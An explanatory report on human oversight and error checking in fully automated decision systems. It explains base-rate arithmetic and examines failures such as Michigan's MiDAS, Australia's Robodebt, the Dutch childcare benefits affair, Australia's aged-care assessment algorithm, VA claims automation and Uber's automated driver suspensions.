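# Human oversight and error checking in fully automated decision systems

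## What is a fully automated decision, and what counts as checking it?

A decision is fully automated if it has a real effect on someone and no person judges the case before it takes effect. For example, a benefits agency's software stops a payment because two income figures differ, or a bank's fraud software freezes an account overnight and no employee looks at it until the customer calls. People wrote the software and may read its monthly statistics, but nobody considered the particular claimant or customer before the payment was stopped or the account was frozen.

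The words "real effect" exclude much everyday software from the definition. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under Britain's main data protection law, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator (which became the Information Commission in September 2026). It contrasts a video service's recommendations, which rarely change much in anyone's life, with an automatic freeze on a bank account, which can upset a person's finances. Lawyers define the boundary more precisely, using the phrase "solely automated".

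### Why organisations automate

The most common reason to automate decisions is speed, especially when an office handles a large volume of cases. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) adds that automation lets a small firm run a larger operation than it otherwise could, and that it makes decisions more consistent, because the same criteria apply to everyone and the organisation can audit and improve them. Cost is another reason, since each additional case costs very little once a program exists. Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, automates routine tasks and uses the staff time it saves to advise and support customers.

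The argument from consistency starts from the fact that two caseworkers with the same file can reach different answers, and the same caseworker can reach different answers on a Monday morning and a Friday afternoon. Automation often replaces a process that already had errors, so the fair comparison for an automated system is with the people it replaced. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial control, the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the related point that designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask that same operator to check that it is working. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, quotes the paper in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

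Automation does change how errors spread. A caseworker who misreads a rule makes mistakes in her own cases, but a program with the same error built in applies it to every claim in the country until somebody notices. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, warns that a single error in a system's design or operation could produce a very large number of incorrect or invalid decisions. It advises agencies to have a plan in place for repairing such decisions before the system goes live.

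### One claim, from data to challenge

In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) describes the core of automated decision-making as three steps: an organisation collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. A benefit claim has a few more steps before and after these.

The agency starts with what the claimant declared on a form and receives her earnings from the tax office. Mistakes can arise even at this stage. If the form asks for take-home pay in the month of work and the tax office records gross pay in the month the employer paid it, the two figures will disagree even though she declared everything honestly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman urges agencies to agree early on what words such as "income" and "spouse" mean in each database they connect, because the rest of the system depends on those definitions.

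Next the software applies a rule or calculates a score. A rule might compute the gap between the two income figures. A score might combine that gap with the claimant's work pattern and payment history into a number between 0 and 1, meant to estimate how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. The software can't use the gap or the score to flag a claim until a person chooses a threshold, such as a gap over €200 or a score above 0.8. That person usually chooses it once, long before the claim comes in. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people.

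The consequences of a flag vary greatly between systems and matter more to the claimant than the flag itself. The agency might pass the file to an investigator or stop the payment at once. Or its software might request information and stop the payment if no answer comes, so that a letter sent to an old address has the same result as an admission. Kela, for example, lists among its automated decisions the cancellation of certain benefits when the customer does not respond to a request for information.

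The next step is to notify the claimant. Kela's automated decisions include a statement that a computer made them, directions to further information and instructions for appealing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends a fuller statement of reasons, including the findings of fact, the evidence behind them, the legal test and the ways to challenge the result. It considers a bare printout of the outcome insufficient. Our claimant needs that detail because a letter saying only that her entitlement has ended would not show her that the whole dispute is about gross and net pay.

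Finally, she might challenge the decision, first inside the agency and then, depending on the country, before an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court.

### Fixed rules and learned models

A system can be fully automated without using artificial intelligence, as the ICO, the EDPS and the Commonwealth Ombudsman all point out. Automated systems range from a program that calculates a payment from a formula in a statute to one that predicts behaviour by machine learning, in which the program derives its own criteria from patterns in past cases.

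In Finland, Kela makes automated decisions using fixed rules, without machine learning or statistical modelling. Job Market Finland's *Instructions and support* explains that section 53e of the country's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority resolve a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the facts that do. The processing must follow rules that the authority drew up from the law. These systems are simple compared with current AI, but they can still stop someone's payments without anyone having reviewed the case.

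If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, the ICO regards the decision as the shop's because the till doesn't evaluate anyone. This distinction may be sensible for data protection law, but it is less useful for error checking. A fixed rule can be badly written, badly coded or given out-of-date data, and the person affected is in the same position whether or not the program evaluated them.

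Fixed-rule systems and learned models call for different checks. Someone who knows the statute can compare a fixed rule with it clause by clause, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to make this possible by tagging each coded rule with the section of the Act it came from. A learned model usually has no such list of rules, so its makers have to compare its outputs with what later turned out to be true. Some error will remain however good the model is. The ICO notes that predictions about people always have a margin of error, and that what is true of a large group may not be true of an individual. Many systems combine the two approaches by applying a fixed threshold to a learned model's score.

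### Where the person stands

Nearly every automated system has people involved somewhere, so the useful question is what they see and when. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) names three positions they can hold, and the names are still in use.

With a human in the loop, a person intervenes in every decision cycle. In a benefits office, for example, an official opens each file and approves or rejects the proposed outcome. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, has a system like this that drafts a decision for the officer in charge, and PRH does not count the result as automated decision-making. The Commission thought that intervening in every cycle was in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

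A human on the loop monitors the system while it runs and can intervene. The Commission's definition also includes intervention during design. For example, a supervisor might look at a screen of the day's decisions and open the ones that look odd, but every decision left unopened remains fully automated.

A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and can decide whether, when and how to use it. This person may see only totals, such as how many claims the software refused this month, how many people complained, and whether refusals rose in one region. Totals can reveal a fault that no single file would show, but they do not help a claimant whose payment is about to stop. A manager who reads the totals but has no power to switch the system off does not meet the Commission's definition.

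Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly divide oversight by time and scale. In their hospital example, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report about one patient is doing real-time oversight. A designer who watches the tool's performance drift over many scans, and eventually retrains it, is doing systemic oversight. They expect a well-run organisation to have both and to assign the duties explicitly. They caution that overseers can introduce their own inaccuracies and biases.

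Human review here means that someone examines the case with the time, information and authority to change the outcome. A person's name on a file does not show that this happened. The ICO adds suitable training to these conditions, and does not count designing the system, entering the data, or spot-checking, which leaves some decisions unchecked. Approving a machine's output without examining the case is rubber-stamping, and the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person formally decides but in practice follows the system. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it did not flag.

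### Review, appeal and audit

People use "review" for several different activities, and official terms don't clear up the ambiguity, since "administrative review" in many countries happens after the decision. The clearest way to distinguish these activities is by when they happen.

Review before effect happens while the outcome is still a proposal. If an official reviewing our claimant's file sees the mismatch, rings the employer and closes the query, the claimant never learns that anything was wrong. Of the three checks, only this one can keep a decision from being fully automated.

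An appeal comes after the decision, and the affected person has to start it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits in real time, with no human looking at the case unless the customer objects. The bank's decisions are fully automated, with an appeal but no review. Software can also decide some appeals. At Finnish Customs, it may grant a request to reconsider a decision, but only an official may refuse one. An official therefore handles the cases where a mistake would hurt the applicant, but the software may wrongly grant some requests.

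An audit examines the system, not just individual complaints. In a random audit, auditors fully re-examine a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone complained about them. Auditors need records to do this, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman wants every system to automatically record each step of a decision and prevent users from altering the record. An audit usually comes too late to prevent harm to the people in the sample, but its findings can change the rule for everyone else.

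The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people challenge, and the overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that are reversed. Neither rate measures a system's accuracy, though both are often mistaken for measures of it. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 20 people appeal and 15 win. The overturn rate is 75%, but we can't be certain from it how many of the other 980 refusals were wrong.

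### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A false positive is a case the system flags, denies or blocks but should have let through. A false negative is a case it lets through but should have flagged, denied or blocked. The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases that really are what the system is meant to detect.

In a hypothetical example, an agency runs 100,000 claims through a fraud detector, and 1% of them are fraudulent. The detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

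| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 (false positives) | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 people the detector flags, 4,950 (about 85%) are innocent, even though most people would call the system fairly accurate on hearing the first two percentages. This happens without any malfunction because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of the honest claimants is still far more people than nearly all of the fraudulent ones.

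In general, write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of fraud the system catches and *f* for the share of honest claims it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are wrong is then

(1 − *b*)*f* ÷ [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bs*].

The same detector's flags are wrong a third of the time when the base rate of fraud is 10%, and 98% of the time when it is 0.1%. An agency that tests its software on files rich in known fraud, and then runs it on the general population, should expect a much larger share of its flags to be wrong than the test suggested.

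An error rate, the share of decisions in a group that are wrong, therefore means little until someone names the group. This detector is wrong on 5% of honest claims, 10% of fraudulent claims, 85% of flagged claims and just over 5% of all claims. Its operator could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, although a program that never flagged a claim would be 99% accurate.

The same table gives a rough idea of how much work checking takes. If an official needs half an hour for each flagged file, examining all 5,850 takes 2,925 hours, well over a year of one person's work. The agency can pay for that, or raise the threshold for flagging and probably miss more fraud. If it instead stops payment on every flagged claim without examining the file, 4,950 honest claimants lose money, and how many get it back will depend largely on how many appeal.

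## How did government systems make thousands of wrong decisions before anyone stopped them?

From October 2013 to August 2015, the unemployment agency in the US state of Michigan let a computer system accuse people of fraud and penalise them without any employee opening the file. Australia began raising welfare debts in a similar way in 2015 and did not stop until November 2019, when it was about to lose in court. Much of the trouble in both places arose because the systems spread people's earnings evenly over periods when their actual earnings had varied. Judges, lawyers and front-line staff noticed problems early, but the agencies took much longer to stop.

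### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $47 million and replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. It compared what people had told the agency with other records, such as the wages their employers reported, in cases going back as far as 2007. If the information did not match, MiDAS could send the person questions, decide that they had committed fraud and set a penalty.

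MiDAS often did not have the record that would have cleared the accused person. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a 2017 article from the Detroit Free Press, uses internal documents and appeal rulings to show how this happened. Some data was lost in the move from the mainframe. Faxed forms went into a separate scanning system that MiDAS could not read, and a man in Marquette received a fraud finding because he had faxed his form. A landscaping worker had truthfully told the agency that he quit his job, and the agency had refused him benefits for that reason. MiDAS still accused him of fraud. At his hearing in April 2014, the agency's own representative conceded that he had not committed fraud.

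An invented example shows the averaging error. A man earns $1,000 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses his job. For the other eight weeks he claims $300 a week in benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. His employer reports wages of $5,000 for the quarter. Averaging that over 13 weeks gives him about $385 a week, including the eight weeks when he had no work, so he appears to have hidden earnings while claiming benefits.

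Averaging wages over a quarter was a common reason for false findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals to this practice in cases where the computer had identified the person and staff had then taken some part. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Adding an employee did little good where averaging was agency practice, since the employee would average the wages too.

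According to the federal appeals court that heard *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* in 2019, MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, but didn't explain why the agency suspected them. They had ten days to answer, and if they missed the deadline the system found fraud by default. The agency's later review shows that talking to claimants could have helped. In 15% of the reversals in that same group, staff contacted the claimant and learned something new.

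Michigan's penalties for unemployment fraud were the highest in the country, at up to four times the overpayment. If the agency demanded back all eight weeks of benefits, the man in the example would owe $2,400 plus a $9,600 penalty. The agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some of those falsely accused also faced criminal charges. The penalties went into a state fund that helped pay for running the agency. The agency had also cut hundreds of jobs around the time MiDAS went live, which left fewer people to answer claimants who called to ask what the letter meant.

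Administrative law judges, who hear appeals against the agency, were in the best position to notice. From April 2014 their rulings mentioned a "glitch" in MiDAS and its inability to read documents. In one case the system had kept paying a man who had failed to register for work, and the agency then accused him of fraud for taking the money. The judge wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious ...". CSG Government Solutions, a consultant to the state, mostly praised the system's efficiency in two reports that year, but also warned that the documents behind converted earnings cases were often no longer available.

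A judge could cancel one finding but had no power over the program that produced it. The judges also saw few of the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, while 62,784 went unchallenged, so about 7% reached an appeal. Agency representatives attended the hearings, so it is less clear why nobody inside the agency acted on the rulings. When the Free Press asked in 2017 whether the data transfer had failed, a spokesman replied that most of the leaders from that time had left, and he never answered the question.

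The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, a few months after claimants sued in federal court. It then reviewed the unchallenged cases and reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that staff had also handled, roughly 44,000 in all. (The newspaper's 93% counts a different set of cases.) The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and that in most of the reversals people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Even by that account, the fraud findings were false positives. For the man in the example, the difference between a mistake and a fraud would be $9,600.

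Compensation for the harm took much longer than refunds. A state appeals court dismissed the claimants' class action, but the Michigan Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019. In July 2022 it ruled that the claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, seven years after the automatic findings ended.

### Australia's Robodebt

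Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits every fortnight, and each payment depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records usually show only what she earned over a longer period, often the whole year. The automated system that the public came to call Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and went national in 2016. It compared the tax office's figures with the earnings people had reported for their benefits, and if nobody supplied fortnightly details, it divided the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights in the period.

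Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A hypothetical worker claims the benefit while unemployed for half the year, then finds a job at A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She reports everything correctly. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

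| Invented example | Real earnings per fortnight | Benefit received | Averaged earnings | Benefit due on the average | Apparent overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights without work | A$0 | A$500 | A$1,000 | A$50 | 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 |
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | None claimed | A$1,000 | None claimed | A$0 |

She owes nothing, but the calculation gives her a debt of A$5,850 because averaging treats half of her wages as if she had earned them in the months when she was on benefits.

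A recipient's true overpayment is the total she received in the fortnights she claimed, minus the benefit due on her actual earnings in each of those fortnights. Robodebt used her average earnings instead. The two results always match if she earned the same amount every fortnight, but people who need benefits for part of a year rarely do. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, notes that data the government already held contradicted the assumption of steady incomes.

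A gap between annual and fortnightly figures can still be a good reason to ask questions. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would investigate such a gap and could ask the employer for pay records. The new scheme removed the officer, and the government instead asked recipients to explain the gap, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. Carney considers this reversal of the burden of proof one of the scheme's central illegalities, because the government's only evidence of a debt was the average.

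*Robodebt*, an essay by the public administration scholar Moynihan, describes the process from the recipient's side. The department sent a letter to whatever address it had on file. The letter gave no phone number for questions and did not say which period the alleged overpayment covered. People had to respond through a website, where a long legal document ended with a button marked "Next". Text at the bottom of the page said that clicking it meant admitting the overpayment and agreeing to repay it, but many people clicked without reading that far. If someone did not respond after several notices, the department registered the debt, took any tax refund and passed the remaining debt to private collectors.

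### Why the warnings about Robodebt failed

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014, before the pilot, that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation, but the government went ahead. Compliance officers raised problems verbally and in writing in early 2016, but their leaders dismissed them. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents charities and community organisations, asked the government to suspend the scheme. Moynihan attributes this resistance partly to how officials measured success. The government wanted to save A$4.77 billion, and senior public servants treated savings as a target, so every false debt counted towards that target unless someone got it cancelled.

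Tribunals should have been a stronger check. Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department accepted these decisions without appealing and kept averaging income for everyone else. An appeal would have put the legal question before a higher level of the tribunal that published its rulings. Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, says that the government "gamed" review. He estimates that tribunals corrected 0.05% of robodebts, which would be about 400 out of almost 800,000.

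The Commonwealth Ombudsman and two Senate inquiries also investigated the scheme but didn't stop it. The Ombudsman's 2017 report recommended clearer letters and better support for recipients but left the averaging in place. The Royal Commission into the scheme later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

Robodebt ended after a recipient, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of legal aid lawyers. The government conceded before trial, and in November 2019 the court declared the debt invalid. Income averaging stopped that month. By Carney's figures, the scheme had raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. A further settlement in 2025, costing A$548.5 million, brought the total to A$2.4 billion.

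In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal and criticised ministers as well as public servants. Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister at the start and later became prime minister, rejected its findings against him. Recipients suffered psychologically as well as financially. Moynihan describes severe stress and depression, and links the scheme to at least two suicides.

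Some data-matching schemes handle discrepancies better. Carney contrasts Robodebt with a Swedish student welfare programme in which case officers explained the income figures and let people correct them immediately. Incomes in the Swedish programme also varied over the year, but students could settle discrepancies before they became debts.

Although Michigan was looking for fraud and Australia for overpayments, five failure conditions were present in both cases:

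- Nobody appears to have measured how often the system was wrong while it was running.
- The people who reviewed cases lacked the time, information or authority to put things right.
- Many of those affected did not know what they had to answer, or had no workable way to answer it.
- When someone won a case, the rule that had produced the error stayed the same.
- The agency gained from errors, or at least didn't bear their cost.

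### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials made most of the harmful decisions, but a computer model helped choose whom they investigated. The tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, *Xenophobic Machines*, found that officials who received high-risk files got no explanation of the scores and had to work out for themselves what might be wrong.

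Profiling of this kind distributes errors unequally even if officials treat every file they open the same way. If they examine one group's applications more often, they will find more of that group's missing signatures and late payments. A model trained on the results may then rate the group as even riskier.

The recovery rules made small faults expensive. Suppose a family receives €12,000 towards childcare costing €13,000, and can prove that it paid only €800 of its €1,000 share. A proportionate correction might be a few hundred euros. The tax administration would have reclaimed the entire €12,000, because it read the law as giving parents no entitlement unless they could show they had paid their full share. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and those accused of fraud or gross negligence could also lose the right to a normal repayment plan.

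Here too, people inside and outside the government noticed the problem. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017, and that year a lawyer at the tax administration wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so courts reviewing individual parents' cases confirmed the rule that caused the harm. Carney cites research by Maarten Bouwmeester, who blames the weakness of such controls on complicated rules and procedures, a lack of legal aid, limited transparency and political pressure for strict conditions on welfare. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

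### Australian automation since Robodebt

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government and a body to monitor and audit it. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, wrote in 2026 that neither existed yet (*We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt*, The New Daily). Her main example was a new automated system that the government had since introduced in home care for older people.

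An assessor interviews an older person and records the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm with fixed rules then converts the answers into a classification, which determines how much care the government will fund. Assessors could override the result until 1 November 2025. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government decided in the run-up to its 2024–25 budget to remove this power.

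According to emails released by the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), officials called assessment delegates formally set the classification, but they must use the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. The minister, Sam Rae, relied on a similar distinction when he defended the tool in parliament, while workers disputed his account (HelloCare, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors*, 2026). An official who can't change an outcome she believes is wrong has no authority over it, so her involvement is not human review in the sense used here.

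The same restriction applies after the decision. According to Chaney, a reviewer in the department or at the tribunal can only order another assessment and have the system decide again. A new assessment can correct something the first assessor recorded wrongly, such as a claim that a man can shower alone when he can't. But if the answers were right and the rules handle his condition badly, a fixed-rule program will return the same classification unless the assessor changes the answers.

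Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that about 800 older people had asked for a review of their assessments. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that requests rose nearly sixfold. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, told Open Forum of her "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. These complaints are good evidence of discontent, but they don't show how many classifications are wrong. Delays are also hard to attribute to the algorithm alone. The Australian National Audit Office records that about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, the month before assessors lost the power to override.

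This time official scrutiny came within the first year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026, which the Australian Human Rights Commission (2026) welcomed, stressing the need for human oversight and accessible review. In July the government made a concession, but it did not satisfy critics, according to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026). The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. A Senate committee has since called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil (2026) in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*.

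In this case, assessors could notice errors because they see both the older person and the result. They noticed errors and said so, but the government had removed their power to override the result. The same issue is about to arise in disability support. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes plans for the National Disability Insurance Scheme to use computer-guided tools to generate participants' budgets, and Chaney says human decision-makers would not be able to override those either.

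### Survivor benefits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has one system that decides some claims by itself and another that only helps employees decide. The first handles monthly payments to the families of veterans who died of a condition connected to their service. It reads documents such as death certificates and applies fixed rules. If the rules allow the payment, the system approves it and writes the letter. Otherwise, the claim goes to an employee, so a refusal always involves a person, as at Finnish Customs.

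The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) tested 160 of roughly 8,100 automated approvals from September 2023 to August 2024. The evidence supported most of them, but nine had errors that affected payments. From these, the inspectors estimated that at least 2% of all the approvals led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. Those are cautious lower limits, and the central estimates were about 5% and $6.7 million, with wide margins of error because the sample contained only nine such errors. Task & Purpose describes one of the cases, in which the system took two days to wrongly approve $22,692 for the family of a veteran who had died of heart disease.

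Most of these wrong approvals are false negatives, but they can still hurt the family if the VA later asks for the money back. Some other errors left families with too little money, for example by omitting an extra allowance for a surviving spouse who needed a caregiver.

The letters were worse than the payments. Nearly all the decisions had at least one legal or procedural defect, and most listed only the death certificate as evidence. At least 7,000 letters left out findings in the family's favour, such as that the death was connected to military service. The omission matters because those findings normally bind the officials who handle any later claim.

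In April 2020, before the system was fully in use, a VA analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The service in charge concluded that the decision and the letter together met the legal requirement, and it closed the report within the month. Later quality checks missed the problem because the checklist for automated claims covered whether the software had read the data and followed its rules, but left out much of what reviewers check in an employee's work. A program with a defective rule can pass that test while making the same mistake in every case.

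Congress was also poorly placed to catch the problem. In a 2022 law, Congress had asked the VA to explain how it would follow certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The plan the VA sent to Congress did not disclose that the agency already approved some survivors' claims with no human involvement.

The VA disputed parts of the report. It said its automated decisions complied with all legal requirements, and its lawyers had advised that the principles in the 2022 law were aspirational. It also argued that a checklist for automated claims need not match the one for manual claims, which checks for variation between employees that software doesn't have. It still agreed to revise the checklist and promised fuller letters on a new platform by the end of October 2026.

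### The tool that helps VA employees decide disability claims

The second system, Automated Decision Support, gathers evidence from a veteran's records and summarises it for the employee who decides a disability claim. The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military, reports that the system is part of a $485 million contract with IBM and now covers more than 170 diagnostic codes. Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at the VA, told the outlet that the software does not make the final decision. He said the agency wanted it because gathering and interpreting evidence took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending.

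An inaccurate summary can still lead to a wrong decision. In *VA’s Automated Benefits System Made Errors*, Kime reports that automation had contributed to inaccurate ratings in 27% of the high blood pressure claims the inspector general examined in 2023. The tool had missed relevant information and failed to recognise duplicates. The VA says it has since made several improvements, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025. Jason Anderson, who decided claims at the VA until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool made him faster but was "really hit or miss", and that he often had to find what it had overlooked.

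Complaints continued through 2026. A member of Congress said that some employees were seeing incorrect information from claims technology, according to *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026). In November, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported employees' accounts of an automated tool whose mistakes could lead to delayed or denied benefits. The VA says employees can correct for the software. A senior official told lawmakers that if evidence is missing from the tool, the decision-maker can find it (Government Executive, 2026).

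That answer depends on the employee having enough time. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) describes mandatory overtime, a net loss of 2,400 claims processors since January 2025, and staff who risk dismissal if they miss production targets. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, told NOTUS that these pressures give some staff an incentive to click "approve" because the AI's output indicated the claim was fine. That would be rubber-stamping, but his remark is an outsider's impression and doesn't show how often it happens.

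By contrast, the VA's published figures show that about 83% of claims were free of errors in mid-2026, up from a low of around 79% in 2024, and that the number of claims waiting more than 125 days had fallen from over 400,000 to around 70,000. According to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*, Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, credited automation with helping to process a record number of claims. The inspector general's office told NOTUS that its audits find a higher error rate than the VA does because the VA uses a more limited checklist.

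This evidence does not separate the software's effect from that of other changes at the agency, which hired thousands of inexperienced processors after 2022, then lost staff and raised its targets, all while extending the tool to more conditions. The accounts of the software's mistakes are credible, since they come from people who used it and fit what the inspector general found in 2023. But they do not show that the software raised the overall error rate, or even that the rate rose in 2026.

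A technology fellow who joined the VA in October 2020 did measure the effect of an earlier tool, which the agency expected to cut three to five days from each decision. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that he analyzed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed them by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases. By his account, the agency repackaged the tool without changing the underlying model and put it back into use. The agency withdrew the tool in July 2021, conceding that it probably did not reduce waiting times, and removed him the same month. In September 2026 a federal appeals court revived his whistleblower case, which a government employment board had dismissed without a full hearing. The court found his allegations of gross mismanagement detailed enough to proceed, but did not decide whether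 the VA had removed him because of them.

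## How do automated decisions fail in private companies?

Uber and the large US health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth have all faced legal action over decisions that software made or prepared. Uber's software blocked drivers from its app, which cut off their income. Cigna's software picked out medical claims to refuse, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. UnitedHealth is in court over a tool that predicts what care patients will need after leaving hospital. The evidence is strongest against Uber, because a regulator has made formal findings. Most of what is public about UnitedHealth's tool is still allegation.

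### Uber's automatic suspensions

Uber's drivers get their work through an app, so they can't take rides if their accounts are blocked. Uber's software temporarily blocked accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. If a driver's ratings stayed low, the software removed the driver permanently. The case covers events between 2018 and 2022.

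The software checked drivers' behavior for signs of fraud. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives two examples: taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

Whether a detour is fraudulent depends on the driver's reasons, which a trip record may not show. Suppose an Uber driver goes three kilometres out of her way because the police have closed a bridge. On a map, her route looks the same as that of a driver who is padding the fare. An employee could look up the road closure or ask her about it. If software blocks her account first, she has to explain afterwards, with no income from Uber in the meantime.

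In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The case went to the Dutch Data Protection Authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines in the same case: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

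The Dutch authority announced the third fine, of €824,990,000, on 21 August 2026. It found that Uber had broken the EU's ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The CNIL's summary refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. The authority accepts that Uber has since stopped the violations.

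Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 there was no final judgment. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber says that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that Uber now has human reviews and lets drivers appeal. Uber also told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The latter claim contradicts the authority's finding about drivers with low ratings. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports a weaker claim, that Uber "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automation alone.

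Uber says the fine is disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years, other reasons for deactivation, and temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which may have been much more common. The authority hasn't published a total either, so the public record doesn't show how many drivers lost work or how many of them had done nothing wrong.

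### The reviewers in Kraków

Outsiders can't easily judge Uber's assurance that people review its decisions, but a Dutch court examined an earlier assurance in a separate case. Drivers had sued Uber for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud, and Uber replied that its Risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after a fraud signal.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that Uber had not shown its team's reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and never heard their side. The court could not identify any case in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

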